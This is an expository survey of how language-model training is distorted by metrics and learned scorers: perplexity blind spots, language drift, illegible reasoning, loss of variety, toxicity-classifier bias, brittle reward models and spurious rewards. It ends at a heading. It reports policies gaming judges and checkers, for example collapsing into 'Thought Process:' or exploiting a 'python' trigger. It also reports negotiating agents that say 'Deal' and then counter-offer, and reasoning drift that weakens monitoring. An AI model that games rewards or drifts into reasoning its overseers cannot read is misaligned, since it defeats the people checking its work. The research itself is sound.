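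### What each measure detects

The usual measure of fluency is perplexity, which researchers compute from the probabilities that a language model gives to a text of k tokens:

$$\mathrm{PPL}(y)=\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{t=1}^{k}\log P(y_t\mid y_{<t})\Big)$$

A perplexity of 12 means the measuring model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 12 equally likely tokens.

Repetition needs a separate measure, such as the share of n-grams that are distinct. The phrase "on the table table table table" has five word pairs, of which three are different, so its score is 0.6. A low share indicates a loop when measured within one text, and similarity between texts when measured over many pooled texts. Self-BLEU measures that similarity more directly by computing each text's BLEU score with the other texts as references. It misses paraphrases, so researchers also convert texts into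 lists of numbers that represent their meaning and compare those.

Perplexity can't detect a lack of variety across outputs because it scores one text at a time. If a policy answers a thousand requests with the same well-formed sentence, its average perplexity is that sentence's perplexity.

| Problem | Example | Perplexity | A better measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repetitive loops | A phrase repeated to the end of the text | Very low | Distinct n-grams within a text |
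| Ungrammatical text | "In 11 races. . The race." | Usually high | Human ratings of readability |
| Private code | "Punk" used to mean "child" | High or normal | Whether people understand the message |
| Sameness | One sentence in 4,418 of 10,000 samples | Normal | Similarity across samples |

### Loops without any reward training

*The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) studied a GPT-2 model with 762 million parameters and no reward training. The model continued the openings of 5,000 web pages, using several methods of choosing tokens. In the table, a text counts as a loop if it ends with the same phrase at least three times in a row.

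| Method | Perplexity | Texts ending in a loop | Self-BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human text | 12.38 | 0.28% | 0.31 |
| Most probable token each time | 1.50 | 73.66% | 0.50 |
| Beam search | 1.48 | 28.94% | 0.44 |
| Sampling from all tokens | 22.73 | 0.22% | 0.28 |
| Nucleus sampling | 13.13 | 0.36% | 0.32 |

Beam search can get stuck repeating a phrase, because each repetition makes the next one more probable. In one example, it continued a story about unicorns by repeating the name of a Mexican university. Better search wouldn't help, since the model gives human text a lower probability per token than it gives these loops. Beam search's output would look about eight times better than human writing if judged by perplexity alone. Holtzman and colleagues suggested that people avoid stating the obvious, so good writing is regularly a little surprising.

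Beam search in effect uses the model's own probability as a reward and optimises it hard. The result is much like overoptimisation, even though the model's weights don't change.

Sampling from all tokens has the opposite fault. The vocabulary contains tens of thousands of unlikely tokens, and together they come up often enough to make the text incoherent. Nucleus sampling, which the paper introduced, samples only from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen total, such as 0.95. The set shrinks to a few tokens when the next word is nearly certain and can grow to a thousand when many words would fit. This method scored highest, 0.97, on a test combining human judgements with model probabilities, against 0.67 for unrestricted sampling. Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023), in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, later proved that dropping tokens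 below a probability threshold can guarantee that every remaining token is possible in the true language.

### Agents that stopped speaking English

Reward training can produce private codes. In *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), Lewis, Yarats and colleagues trained agents on 5,808 human negotiations over how to divide books, hats and balls, where each side's values for the items were hidden from the other. The agents then practised against each other, with the value of the final deal as the reward. When the team updated both agents, the agents' messages diverged from human language. To avoid this in the reported experiments, the team froze one agent and made one likelihood update on human dialogue after every four reward updates, so the paper doesn't measure the divergence.

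With these safeguards, perplexity on human messages rose only from 5.47 to 5.86. Lewis and colleagues noted that even this increase might reflect a change of strategy rather than worse English. But agents that combined reward training with simulated look-ahead often opened with "I agree" or "Deal" and then made a counter-offer, which frustrated human partners. People in the training dialogues rarely kept negotiating after such an opening, so the agents had probably learned to use it to get offers accepted.

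Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019), in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, set up a task to measure the drift. One agent translated French image captions into English, and another translated that English into German. The first agent's reward was the log-probability that the second gave to the correct German. The reward did not require the first agent's output to remain English.

| Training | French to English (BLEU) | French to German (BLEU) |
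|---|---|---|
| Before joint training | 27.18 | 16.30 |
| Second agent only | 27.18 | 22.37 |
| Both agents | 12.38 | 24.51 |
| Both, with a language-model reward | 21.63 | 26.88 |
| Both, with language-model and image rewards | 23.65 | 27.87 |

Training both agents improved the German while the English score fell by more than half. One message began "a old teaching black watching on the table table table table" and kept repeating "table", but the second agent still produced a reasonable German sentence about an old man looking at a table. In another run, the first agent used "punk" for "child" in 15 of 35 captions, although nothing in the training data connected the two words.

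The added language-model reward favoured messages that were probable English and restored most of the grammar, but it couldn't ensure that the messages had the right meaning. A further reward for matching the captioned image helped, and Lee and colleagues then saw no case like "punk". Without the image reward, the messages were slightly more probable as English but worse as translations, so ranking the two systems by perplexity would have put the worse translator first.

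A single measure of variety can mislead. On one set of sentences, unconstrained training widened the agent's vocabulary, raising the number of distinct tokens in the whole output from 4,657 to 4,933. But the agent also repeated itself more within sentences, and the number of distinct tokens per sentence fell from 17.9 to 13.6.

### Three kinds of drift and the remedies

Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020), in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, compared remedies in a guessing game. A speaker saw two similar pictures and described one, and a listener had to pick it out. The researchers trained speaker and listener together, then tested the speakers with human listeners. Random guessing would succeed half the time. The last column gives the average log-probability of the messages under an ordinary language model.

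| Speaker | Success with its partner | Success with people | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captioning model, no reward | 77% | 78% | −8.6 |
| Reward only, from scratch | 98% | 50% | – |
| Captioning model trained on the reward | 82% | 62% | −442.0 |
| Same, with a KL penalty | 79% | 69% | −11.8 |
| Reward and captioning loss together | 94% | 71% | −18.1 |
| Frozen captioning model, reranked | 83% | 86% | −10.0 |

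The speaker trained from scratch communicated almost perfectly with its partner, but people could not understand its messages. Although the KL penalty restored most of the messages' lost log-probability, people still understood the penalised speaker less well than the original captioning model. Reranking worked best, and it could not damage the grammar because it drew 20 captions from the frozen model and used the reward only to learn which to choose. Lazaridou and colleagues noted that reranking might fail with a general-purpose model such as GPT-2, because its samples might not include a suitable message.

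They distinguished structural drift, in which grammar breaks down, from semantic drift, in which a message no longer fits what it describes. They also identified pragmatic drift, in which speaker and listener come to interpret a message differently from people. To isolate pragmatic drift, they let the speaker choose only among true captions written by people. As they allowed reward training to change more of both networks, the speaker's success with its partner rose from 88% to 96%, while its success with people fell from 92% to 88%. In one case the speaker chose "Mike has a hat", which was true of both pictures, but the listener still picked the right picture, perhaps because the pair had come to use the phrase for a yellow hat. Measures of fluency could not detect this drift because people had written every caption.

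Training the listener on human captions beforehand and then freezing it also raised people's success with the KL-penalised speaker from 69% to 75%.

### Why readability has no protection

In all these experiments, the reward depended on whether the message worked and not on whether a person could read it. Reasoning models are in the same position when only the final answer earns a reward. If z is the written reasoning and y the correct answer to problem x, the expected reward is

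$$\sum_z \pi(z\mid x)\,\pi(y\mid x,z)$$

Suppose that reasoning in plain English and reasoning in a private code both lead to the right answer 80% of the time. Any mixture of the two gets an average reward of 0.8, so training does nothing to preserve the English. If the code is right 81% of the time instead, training favours it.

*On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) proves this argument formally. It defines drift as the KL divergence from human language to the policy, averaged over prompts, and shows that a reward based only on the answer sets no upper limit on drift. Supervised fine-tuning does set a limit, because the model imitates a fixed body of text. The theorem shows that drift is possible but doesn't show that it is likely. It also leaves out the KL penalty, which would discourage drift.

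They also prove that limiting drift always limits the highest achievable reward, and conclude that readable reasoning may have to be given up for performance. That conclusion goes further than the proof supports, because their measure of drift covers the answer as well as the reasoning. A policy that writes flawless English still drifts without limit as it approaches certainty about the right answer, because it gives ever less probability to the wrong answers people would write. A constraint that lowers the highest achievable reward can also help training find a better policy, as in Lee and colleagues' experiment, where the constraints on English improved the German.

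### Mixed languages in DeepSeek-R1-Zero

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero from a pretrained model with rewards only for correct answers and for putting the reasoning between the right tags. According to DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), accuracy on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but the reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. Training included a KL penalty, but its coefficient was only 0.001. The team also replaced the reference model with the current policy every 400 steps, so the reference could drift along with the policy.

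For the next model, R1, the team first fine-tuned on thousands of examples of readable, conversational reasoning. It then added a language-consistency reward:

$$r_{\text{language}}=\frac{\text{words in the target language}}{\text{all words in the reasoning}}$$

DeepSeek tested this reward separately on a model with 7 billion weights. Language consistency gradually declined during training without the reward and stayed stable with it. The reward left mathematics scores about the same and slightly lowered programming scores. DeepSeek accepted the loss because people found the output more readable. Sullivan and Koller cite the drop in support of their theorem, but a slight drop on one of two benchmarks is weak evidence. They also doubt that language mixing is always drift, since bilingual people do it too.

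The reward counts English words whether or not they make sense together. A contributor to the LessWrong discussion *the unintelligibility is ours notes on chain of thought* quotes reasoning by OpenAI's o3 that includes "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". This phrase would receive the full reward because every word is English. The contributor argues that repeating a word is unlikely to be an efficient shorthand and compares the phrase to language drift, in which style changes because nothing constrains it.

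### Reasoning that people cannot follow

By 2026, odd language had appeared in the products of several companies. Sullivan and Koller quote reasoning from an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 by the testing organisation METR, which includes fragments such as "But forging above" and "Ear illusions". Ordinary users see milder cases. One online tool translates the prose of Anthropic's Claude models into plain English, turning "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land" into "Only owners can merge". These examples don't show how common the problem is or which part of training caused it. Odd language in a model's reasoning matters for safety because developers read that reasoning to check what the model is trying to do.

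Researchers still don't agree on how to measure legibility. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) finds that earlier work defined it inconsistently. Some researchers asked people or an AI judge whether they could follow the reasoning, while others tested whether a weaker model could use it to catch bad answers. Reasoning that reads well sentence by sentence can still skip a step that only a stronger model could fill in.

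In their own test, Sullivan and Koller showed three small models part of a policy's reasoning without the question and recorded how often the small models guessed the policy's eventual answer. They ran the test on three pretrained models with 1 to 1.5 billion weights, each trained on school mathematics in two ways, by reward and by imitation. On a scale where zero means equal legibility, reasoning was less legible after reward training than after imitation for Llama (−0.24) and Gemma (−0.17), but slightly more legible for Qwen (+0.02).

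They attribute the difference to what each model already knew. Before training, Qwen's first answer was right 61% of the time, and much of its improvement to 79% came from learning to stop after answering. Llama rose from 8% to 23% and Gemma from 3% to 12%, so both had to learn something new. These results fit the idea that drift accompanies new skills, but with only three small models and one dataset, other differences between the models could also explain them. Llama and Gemma models from separate reward-trained runs also had more trouble following each other's reasoning than models from separate imitation-trained runs did. If that holds for large models, a developer could not rely on one reward-trained copy of a model to monitor another.

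### Fluent text that is nearly the same

Preference training has largely avoided broken grammar, partly because raters reject it. Loss of variety is harder for them to notice, because they compare two answers to one prompt and don't see the model's many other answers.

The standard early evidence is a 2023 study by Kirk and colleagues, which used models that are now old. They found that RLHF generalised better to new kinds of prompt than supervised fine-tuning but greatly reduced variety. According to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), variety fell both among answers to the same prompt and across answers to different prompts.

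Later work has confirmed the loss of variety but has not settled which stage of training causes it. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026), a study of how models narrow the range of topics, reports that researchers have most consistently named post-training as the main cause. Post-training includes every stage after the initial training on web text, and *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that the stage responsible differs by model family, with some losing most of their variety in supervised fine-tuning and others in direct preference optimisation. The same paper found that some models were more varied than the target data, and that further fine-tuning could correct both too little and too much variety.

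Different companies' models also give similar answers. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Most of the answers compared time to a river or, less often, to a weaver. People might also mention rivers often, so this result alone doesn't show that models vary less than people. A 2026 benchmark compared the two directly and found that 15 models' answers to seven surveys varied less than people's.

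Shared web text, raters with similar tastes and training on other models' output could all help make different companies' models resemble each other, which preference training at one company can't do by itself. *Narrowing the Horizon* cites several studies in which training on synthetic text reduced variety further.

### Raters who prefer typical text

Zhang, Yu and colleagues proposed an explanation in *Verbalized Sampling* (2025). Among answers that people had judged equally correct, raters tended to prefer the one that a pretrained model found more probable. Familiar text is easier to read, and people may mistake that ease for quality. If q is a text's true quality and α the strength of the bias, the learned reward is q(y) + α log ρ(y), and the best policy under a KL penalty becomes

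$$\pi^*(y)\propto\rho(y)^{1+\alpha/\beta}\,e^{q(y)/\beta}$$

Suppose three jokes are equally good and the reference model produces them 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. With α = 0.2 and β = 0.1, the exponent is 3, and the shares become 78%, 17% and 5%. The penalty doesn't prevent this, because the reward itself is now higher for whatever the reference model already writes most often.

Variety can be lost even without a bias. If two answers are equally common and one scores only 0.1 higher, then at β = 0.025 the optimal policy gives the higher-scoring one 98% of their combined probability. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* cites a similar 2026 argument that KL-penalised training targets a single dominant answer by construction.

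Neither account explains why variety also falls in supervised fine-tuning, where nobody compares answers. A 2025 study cited in the same paper found that raising the sampling temperature does not restore the lost variety, which suggests that training does more than sharpen the distribution. Zhang and colleagues recovered some of the variety by asking models to list several answers with a probability for each, which increased variety in creative writing by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1.

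### When a narrower output is better

Much of the variety in a pretrained model's output consists of mistakes. Someone who asks for a drug's maximum dose wants the same answer every time, and a company may want its assistant to keep one tone. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026) argues against sameness, but also holds that the right measure of diversity depends on the context and on whom it affects.

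A preference-trained model can offer more variety than a pretrained one if only good answers are counted. For example, a pretrained model might write 90 different stories in 100 attempts, of which 18 are worth reading, while a preference-trained model writes 40 different stories, of which 35 are worth reading. The second model is less varied by the usual measures but gives its user about twice as many good stories to choose from. Shypula and colleagues found this pattern in 2025, with preference-trained models keeping more variety among their high-quality outputs.

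The answer also depends on how many samples someone will use. In reasoning tasks, supervised fine-tuning raises the chance that a single sample is right but lowers the chance that at least one of many is right. This helps a person who reads one sample but hurts a program that generates hundreds and checks each one.

AI help can benefit each user but leave the group worse off. In a 2024 experiment by Doshi and Hauser, help from generative AI raised the ratings of individual stories but made the stories more alike. Each writer had good reason to accept the help, and only someone who read the whole collection could have noticed the loss of variety.

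## Brittleness of learned scorers

Brittleness is a learned scorer's tendency to misjudge texts unlike its training texts, and it can cause errors before anyone trains a policy against the scorer. For example, an early toxicity classifier gave a high score to the harmless sentence "I am a gay man". Reward hacking requires an optimiser that finds texts the scorer overrates and makes them common. Brittleness does harm even without hacking, because developers also use scorers to filter training data and compare models.

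### Distribution shift

A common cause is distribution shift, a difference between the texts a scorer learned from and those it has to judge. In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) checked this for Perspective API, a toxicity scorer that Google's subsidiary Jigsaw trained on online comments. Three of the researchers rated 100 web documents and 100 texts by GPT-2. They agreed with Perspective on 88% of the documents but only 80% of GPT-2's texts, and the correlation between their ratings and its scores fell from 0.83 to 0.65. The drop in correlation is probably not due to chance, but the drop in agreement could be, because the samples are small.

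The shift grows during reward training as the policy changes. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) points out that even a slight rewording produces a token sequence the reward model has probably never seen, which helps explain why scores can change when the meaning doesn't.

### RealToxicityPrompts

Gehman and colleagues measured how often language models write toxic text. They took 100,000 sentences from web pages, 25,000 from each quarter of Perspective's 0-to-1 toxicity scale, and used the first half of each sentence as a prompt. Each model wrote 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens per prompt, and they counted a continuation as toxic if Perspective scored it at 0.5 or more.

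GPT-2 produced at least one toxic continuation out of 25 for 48% of the non-toxic prompts and 88% of the toxic ones. The figures for GPT-3 were 50% and 87%. These models are now old, and counting only the worst of 25 continuations makes the rates look high. If each continuation independently had a 2.6% chance of being toxic, about 48% of prompts would produce at least one toxic continuation.

PPLM reduced GPT-2's toxicity rate on non-toxic prompts to 17%, compared with 23% for further training on non-toxic text and 43% for banning a list of offensive words. All these results, like the later comparison of DExperts and GeDi, depend on Perspective scoring machine-written text accurately.

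### Low scores and false alarms

Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, tested how far low toxicity scores could be trusted. They trained 1.4-billion-parameter models on web text, and for some models they first removed every document that Perspective scored above a threshold. The strictest threshold, 0.05, left 22% of the documents. They also tried an output filter, which sampled up to four continuations and used a separate classifier to choose one with a low score. The table shows how often at least one of 25 continuations was toxic according to Perspective.

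| Method | Non-toxic prompts | Toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| No filtering | 44% | 87% |
| Strictly filtered training data | 17% | 41% |
| Output filter | 5% | 31% |
| Both filters and PPLM | 1% | 8% |

Human raters agreed that the methods reduced toxicity on average, but they disagreed with many of the high scores that remained. After the strongest interventions, they judged most texts that Perspective scored above 0.75 to be non-toxic, although the combination of all three methods left only three such texts to rate.

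Many of the flagged texts mentioned minorities. The word "gay" appeared in 4.1% of the unfiltered model's flagged texts and in 30.2% of those from the model trained on strictly filtered data. One researcher checked 50 continuations and judged 32% to be false alarms, 34% toxic and the rest unclear.

A scorer's alarms can become mostly false as toxic text gets rarer, even if its error rates stay the same. Suppose it flags 90% of toxic texts and 5% of harmless ones. If 100 of 1,000 texts are toxic, it flags 90 toxic and 45 harmless texts, so a third of its alarms are false. If detoxification leaves only 10 toxic texts in 1,000, it flags 9 of them and about 50 harmless ones, so about 85% of its alarms are false. Lowering the score further would then mostly remove harmless text.

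Filtering also made the model worse at predicting text. Its accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage fell from 50.1% to 34.9%, below the 41.9% of an unfiltered model less than a third its size. Its predictions worsened more on text about female actors than on text about male actors, although without filtering it had predicted both equally well.

Average prediction loss can hide such damage. Welbl and colleagues proved that an output filter which accepts every text with probability at least ε raises the loss per token of an n-token text by at most

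$$-\frac{1}{n}\ln\varepsilon$$

If a filter accepted texts about female actors only once in a hundred million attempts, the model would almost never write about them, but its loss on a 100-token text about a female actor would rise by at most 0.18 nats per token.

### Minority dialects and identity terms

Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) measured the harm to dialects directly in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*. They detoxified a GPT-2 model with PPLM, GeDi, further training on non-toxic comments, and output filtering, then measured perplexity on non-toxic tweets in African-American English and on equivalent tweets in what they call White-Aligned English. They also collected non-toxic tweets that mentioned minority identities.

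PPLM multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on the White-Aligned English tweets and by 4.3 on the tweets with identity terms. Without steering, perplexity was about three times as high on African-American English as on White-Aligned English. Strengthening GeDi to an extreme setting raised that ratio to almost 400, but the gap widened with stronger detoxification for every method with measured perplexity.

Crowdworkers also compared GeDi's continuations of 50 tweets in each dialect with the original GPT-2's. They preferred GeDi's for staying on topic only half as often when the prompt was in African-American English. Workers unfamiliar with the dialect may have judged its style and fluency poorly, so the perplexity results are firmer evidence than those ratings.

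Xu and colleagues traced the problem to the labelled data. Annotators who didn't know African-American English often mistook it for toxic language. Identity terms were also common in toxic comments because many of those comments attack minorities. A classifier can therefore lower its training error by treating the dialect or the word "gay" as a sign of toxicity, and detoxification then steers the model away from both. Welbl and colleagues found a similar association in Perspective, which scored 27.9% of tweets in African-American English above 0.5, against 15.4% of White-Aligned tweets.

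### When the scorer itself changes

Jigsaw also retrained Perspective without announcing every update, so the same text could get a different score later. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, rescored RealToxicityPrompts and found that the number of prompts scored as toxic had fallen by about half. When they rescored the outputs of 37 models on a public leaderboard, 24 of the models changed rank, and one by OpenAI rose from 35th to 23rd although its outputs were the same.

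Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, reviewed 241 papers that used or studied Perspective API. Of these, 29 used it to filter training data and 61 used it to evaluate language models. Using one scorer for both jobs conceals its errors. If it wrongly flags a dialect, the filter removes that dialect from the training data, and the evaluation then gives the model a better score for not writing it. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as the service's last day, after which nobody can use it to rescore old outputs. Hartmann and colleagues have released scores for 5.9 million texts so that researchers can still study Perspective.

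### What reward-model benchmarks predict

Researchers usually test a reward model on how often it ranks a good answer above bad ones. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) made this test harder by using mostly new human prompts and asking for the one correct answer among four. Models scored about 20 points lower than on the original RewardBench. The best model averaged 84.1% overall but scored only 66.3% on following precise instructions, such as avoiding the letter "u".

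Scores on the new benchmark correlated strongly with results in best-of-n sampling, but predicted the results of PPO training less well. A reward model built from a different model family than the policy could make the trained policy much worse, even if the reward model scored well on the benchmark. This is what we would expect from distribution shift.

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found a negative correlation between top models' scores on the original RewardBench and the quality of the policies they trained. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared two reward models that write an explanation before choosing an answer. The models' accuracy differed by at most 0.6 points on each of three benchmarks. Each was used to train the same policy with 8 billion weights, and the measured reward rose in both runs. One policy improved, while the other's performance collapsed.

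The two reward models differed more in their explanations than in their verdicts. On one benchmark, the reward model behind the collapse gave a wrong or superficial reason for 59.0% of its correct choices, such as preferring a comforting reply because it used bullet points. The other did so for 40.0%. Across the reward models tested, accuracy correlated with the trained policies' performance at only 0.22 to 0.38, depending on the benchmark. When a choice counted only if its reason was also sound, the correlation was 0.92 to 0.96. The comparison covers few reward models, and another language model judged the reasons, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

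*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) gives another reason why accuracy predicts so poorly. Accuracy counts all ranking mistakes equally, but some do no harm to training and a few help. Weighting mistakes by their likely harm usually improved the prediction, though the correlation could still be weak.

### Rewording and empty answers

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes an experiment with a reward model that scores reasoning step by step. When a policy's answers were harmlessly reworded, 43% of its gain in reward disappeared, because the reward model had been rewarding wording as well as logic.

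Language models used as judges can also approve answers with no content. The survey reports tests in which the answer was a single symbol, such as a colon, or a stock opening phrase. On average, Llama-3-70B accepted 80.6% of these, Qwen2.5-72B 66.8%, GPT-4o 14.6% and OpenAI's o1 6.0%. The judges made these mistakes on fixed test answers, when no policy was being trained.

Training can turn the same weakness into reward hacking. When a policy was trained against one susceptible judge, 94% of its outputs became the words "Thought Process:". With another judge, five of ten training runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly into empty answers.

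### Errors of answer checkers

Answer checkers in RLVR are often fixed programs, but they can be brittle too. Checkers that compare a mathematical answer with a key mostly err by rejecting correct answers written in an unexpected form, such as "0.5" for "1/2". Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which 38.5% of 226,000 rejected answers were correct. In another audit, four configurations of common checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of rewritten answers that were mathematically identical to the key. Tests for computer programs more often err by accepting incorrect programs.

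If a checker accepts wrong answers at rate a and rejects correct ones at rate b, the average reward for a correct answer exceeds that for a wrong one by

$$J=1-a-b$$

On one set of mathematics problems, a rule-based checker had a = 0 and b = 0.104, so J was about 0.90. A language-model checker had a = 0.336 and b = 0.162, so J was about 0.50. When errors are random, a smaller positive J mainly slows learning. For example, one policy reached 72.0% accuracy when training reversed the rewards for 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. But J alone doesn't determine the outcome, since a Llama model collapsed when training reversed the rewards for only 30%.

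Errors that a policy can trigger are more dangerous. In a controlled arithmetic task, a checker that accepted any answer containing the word "python" reduced true accuracy from 85.6% to 0.6%. When the trigger worked only half the time, the policy didn't exploit it, because solving the problem yielded more reward.

### How much the remedies help

Larger scorers often help. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) compared reward models with 7 and 72 billion weights. The larger one kept answer lengths much steadier and raised the policy's accuracy on a mathematics competition by about 3%, but changed programming results by less than 1%. Gupta and Joshi caution that larger judges are not reliably harder to fool. They also cite a checker that was far more accurate than a standard rule-based one but improved the trained policy by only 0.8 points.

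Ensembles of judges help less than their size suggests because the judges tend to make the same mistakes. If nine judges were each right 80% of the time and made independent mistakes, their majority would be right 98% of the time. But one study in the survey estimated that nine leading models were worth about two independent votes. Better ways of combining their votes closed at most 11% of the gap to independent voting.

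Rubrics, which list criteria for a judge to check, help if the criteria are good. A policy trained with rubrics written using reference answers scored 35.9 on a medical benchmark, compared with 32.0 for one trained with rubrics written without them. A strong judge can't make up for missing criteria. In one experiment with a strong judge, other judges that did not see the rubric preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% of prompts.

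Fresh labels work best where the scorer is likely to be wrong. In a study that used the policy's own majority answer as the reward, correct labels for 20% of problems prevented collapse when the researchers chose the problems carefully, but not at random. Retraining judges on symbols and phrases that had fooled them reduced false approvals during policy training from an average of 655 to 42 per run, and prevented all eight collapses seen without retraining. A new search still found inputs that fooled the retrained judges 9% to 31% of the time.

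## Gains that do not come from the reward

Even with an accurate scorer, a score that rises after reinforcement learning doesn't prove that the reward taught the policy anything, because training might have produced the same gain with any reward. To check, researchers repeat the training with a reward that carries no information, such as the same number for every text or the result of a coin toss. Translation researchers ran this test in 2019 and researchers studying RLVR ran it in 2025, and both groups found gains.

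### How a constant reward sharpens a distribution

REINFORCE can slightly sharpen a model's distribution even when the reward is constant. The expected update is zero, but training follows individual samples, and most of them change the probabilities in the same direction. Suppose the model continues "The film was" with "fine" 80% of the time and "superb" 20% of the time, and training adjusts the two logits directly. With a reward of 1 for either word and a step size of 0.5, sampling "fine" raises its probability to 0.83, while sampling "superb" lowers it to 0.64. Four updates in five therefore sharpen the distribution. The rarer updates are larger and nearly cancel the others, but average entropy still falls slightly, from 0.500 to 0.495 nats.

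A real vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, and each context appears only a few times in training. Most unlikely tokens are never sampled, so the likely ones gain probability first. Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019) called this the peakiness effect in *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*. They applied one REINFORCE step, with a reward of 1 for every token, to 10,000 next-token distributions sampled from a pretrained translation model, and average entropy fell from 2.9 to 2.85.

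Another simulation used an informative reward: 2 for the best token, 1 for the ten tokens that were initially most probable, and 0 for the rest. Within 100,000 steps, the best token became the most probable only if it had started in second place. If it had started below fourth place, its probability barely rose even after a million steps. In the real translation model, when the top choice was wrong, the right token ranked fourth or lower about half the time. If the real model behaves like the simulation, REINFORCE could correct only the errors where the right token already ranked close to the top.

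### A constant reward matches BLEU

Choshen and colleagues then trained a German-to-English model with a reward based on BLEU. Average entropy fell from 3.45 to 2.82, but BLEU rose only from 30.31 to 30.73. With a constant reward of 1, BLEU reached 30.72. Subtracting a baseline that brought the average reward to zero stopped the model from learning, although a baseline should leave the expected update unchanged. They concluded that the improvement probably came at least partly from peakiness.

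Earlier work on text GANs had shown that a sharper distribution can score better without any reward. In *Language GANs Falling Short*, Caccia, Larochelle and colleagues (2018) reused SeqGAN's artificial test, on which lower scores are better. SeqGAN had scored 8.74, and the best of three later models had scored 6.91. A likelihood-trained model scored 9.40 at a temperature of 1. When they sharpened its distribution by lowering the temperature, it scored 5.50 at 0.4 and 4.58 at 0.001.

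This test does not measure variety, so Caccia and colleagues also varied the temperature of every model and compared quality at equal levels of variety. Likelihood training beat the GANs trained with reinforcement learning throughout the range, even though the team tried six times as many settings for its own GAN.

Temperature can't fully explain the translation result, however. It doesn't affect which token ranks first, but after reward training more of the correct tokens ranked first and fewer ranked second. The constant reward produced a similar shift, which peakiness alone doesn't explain either.

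### When informative rewards help

Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021), in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, suspected that the 2019 experiment had left the model little to learn because its reward training reused the pretraining data. They tested one model on the dataset it was pretrained on and another on a new dataset. The last column shows how much sharper the second model became.

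| Training | BLEU, familiar texts | BLEU, new texts | Rise in top token's probability, new texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 34.12 | 20.35 | – |
| Constant reward | 34.13 | 20.35 | 115% |
| BLEU reward | 34.24 | 22.62 | 89% |
| BLEU reward minus average | 34.40 | 24.53 | 95% |
| BLEU reward, five samples compared | 34.68 | 27.08 | 104% |

On new texts, the constant reward sharpened the model's output distribution most but did not improve its translations. Lowering the learning rate gave an average gain of only 0.09 BLEU. Informative rewards gained up to 6.7 BLEU, and subtracting a baseline from them helped instead of stopping learning. Fine-tuning on human translations still did better, reaching 29.38 BLEU.

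On familiar texts, even informative rewards raised scores by only about half a point. When gains are this small, a side effect of training can look like learning from the reward. But Kiegeland and Kreutzer's constant reward did not reproduce the 0.4-point gain reported in 2019 even on these texts, so the earlier result also seems to depend on the training settings.

### Random rewards on mathematics problems

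The question came up again in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model specialised in mathematics, using group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). This method samples several answers to each question and subtracts the group's average reward, so a constant reward has no effect. They confirmed this with a reward that was always 0. Their random reward was a separate coin toss for each answer.

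The model started at 49.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems. The table shows its gains, in percentage points, on MATH-500 and on AIME 2024, a harder competition.

| Reward given for | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | +29.1 | +15.3 |
| Selected wrong answers | +24.1 | +10.2 |
| A coin toss | +21.4 | +10.2 |
| Putting an answer in a box | +13.8 | +10.3 |

The results did not carry over to Llama and OLMo models, which gained little from random rewards or got worse. On AIME 2025, whose problems were written after the models' training data was collected, the uninformative and weak rewards changed Qwen's score by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

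Shao and colleagues traced much of the gain to the model's existing habit of writing Python code, which it did in 65% of its answers although it could not run the code. Its answers were right 60.9% of the time with code and 35.0% without. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code to as much as 95.6%. Making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised accuracy by 15 points without any training, but the same opening lowered accuracy for Llama and OLMo.

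With correct rewards, by contrast, the model used code more at first, then less as it got better at reasoning in words. This suggests that the model learned something from correct rewards that it did not learn from random ones.

### Is clipping the cause?

In their 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues attribute the gains from random rewards to clipping, the part of GRPO that limits how much one update can raise a token's probability. With a limit of 20%, a probability of 0.50 can rise to 0.60, but one of 0.010 can rise only to 0.012, so likely tokens can gain more. In their original tests, random rewards gave no robust improvement without clipping, though some individual runs improved by chance.

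Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, found nearly the opposite. Their runs often improved without clipping and could get worse with it. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and they calculated that the ordinary update was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. This does not show that clipping's effect is negligible, because ordinary updates average to zero under random rewards, while even a small consistent bias can add up. The improvement without clipping is better evidence that clipping is unnecessary.

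### Had the model memorised the problems?

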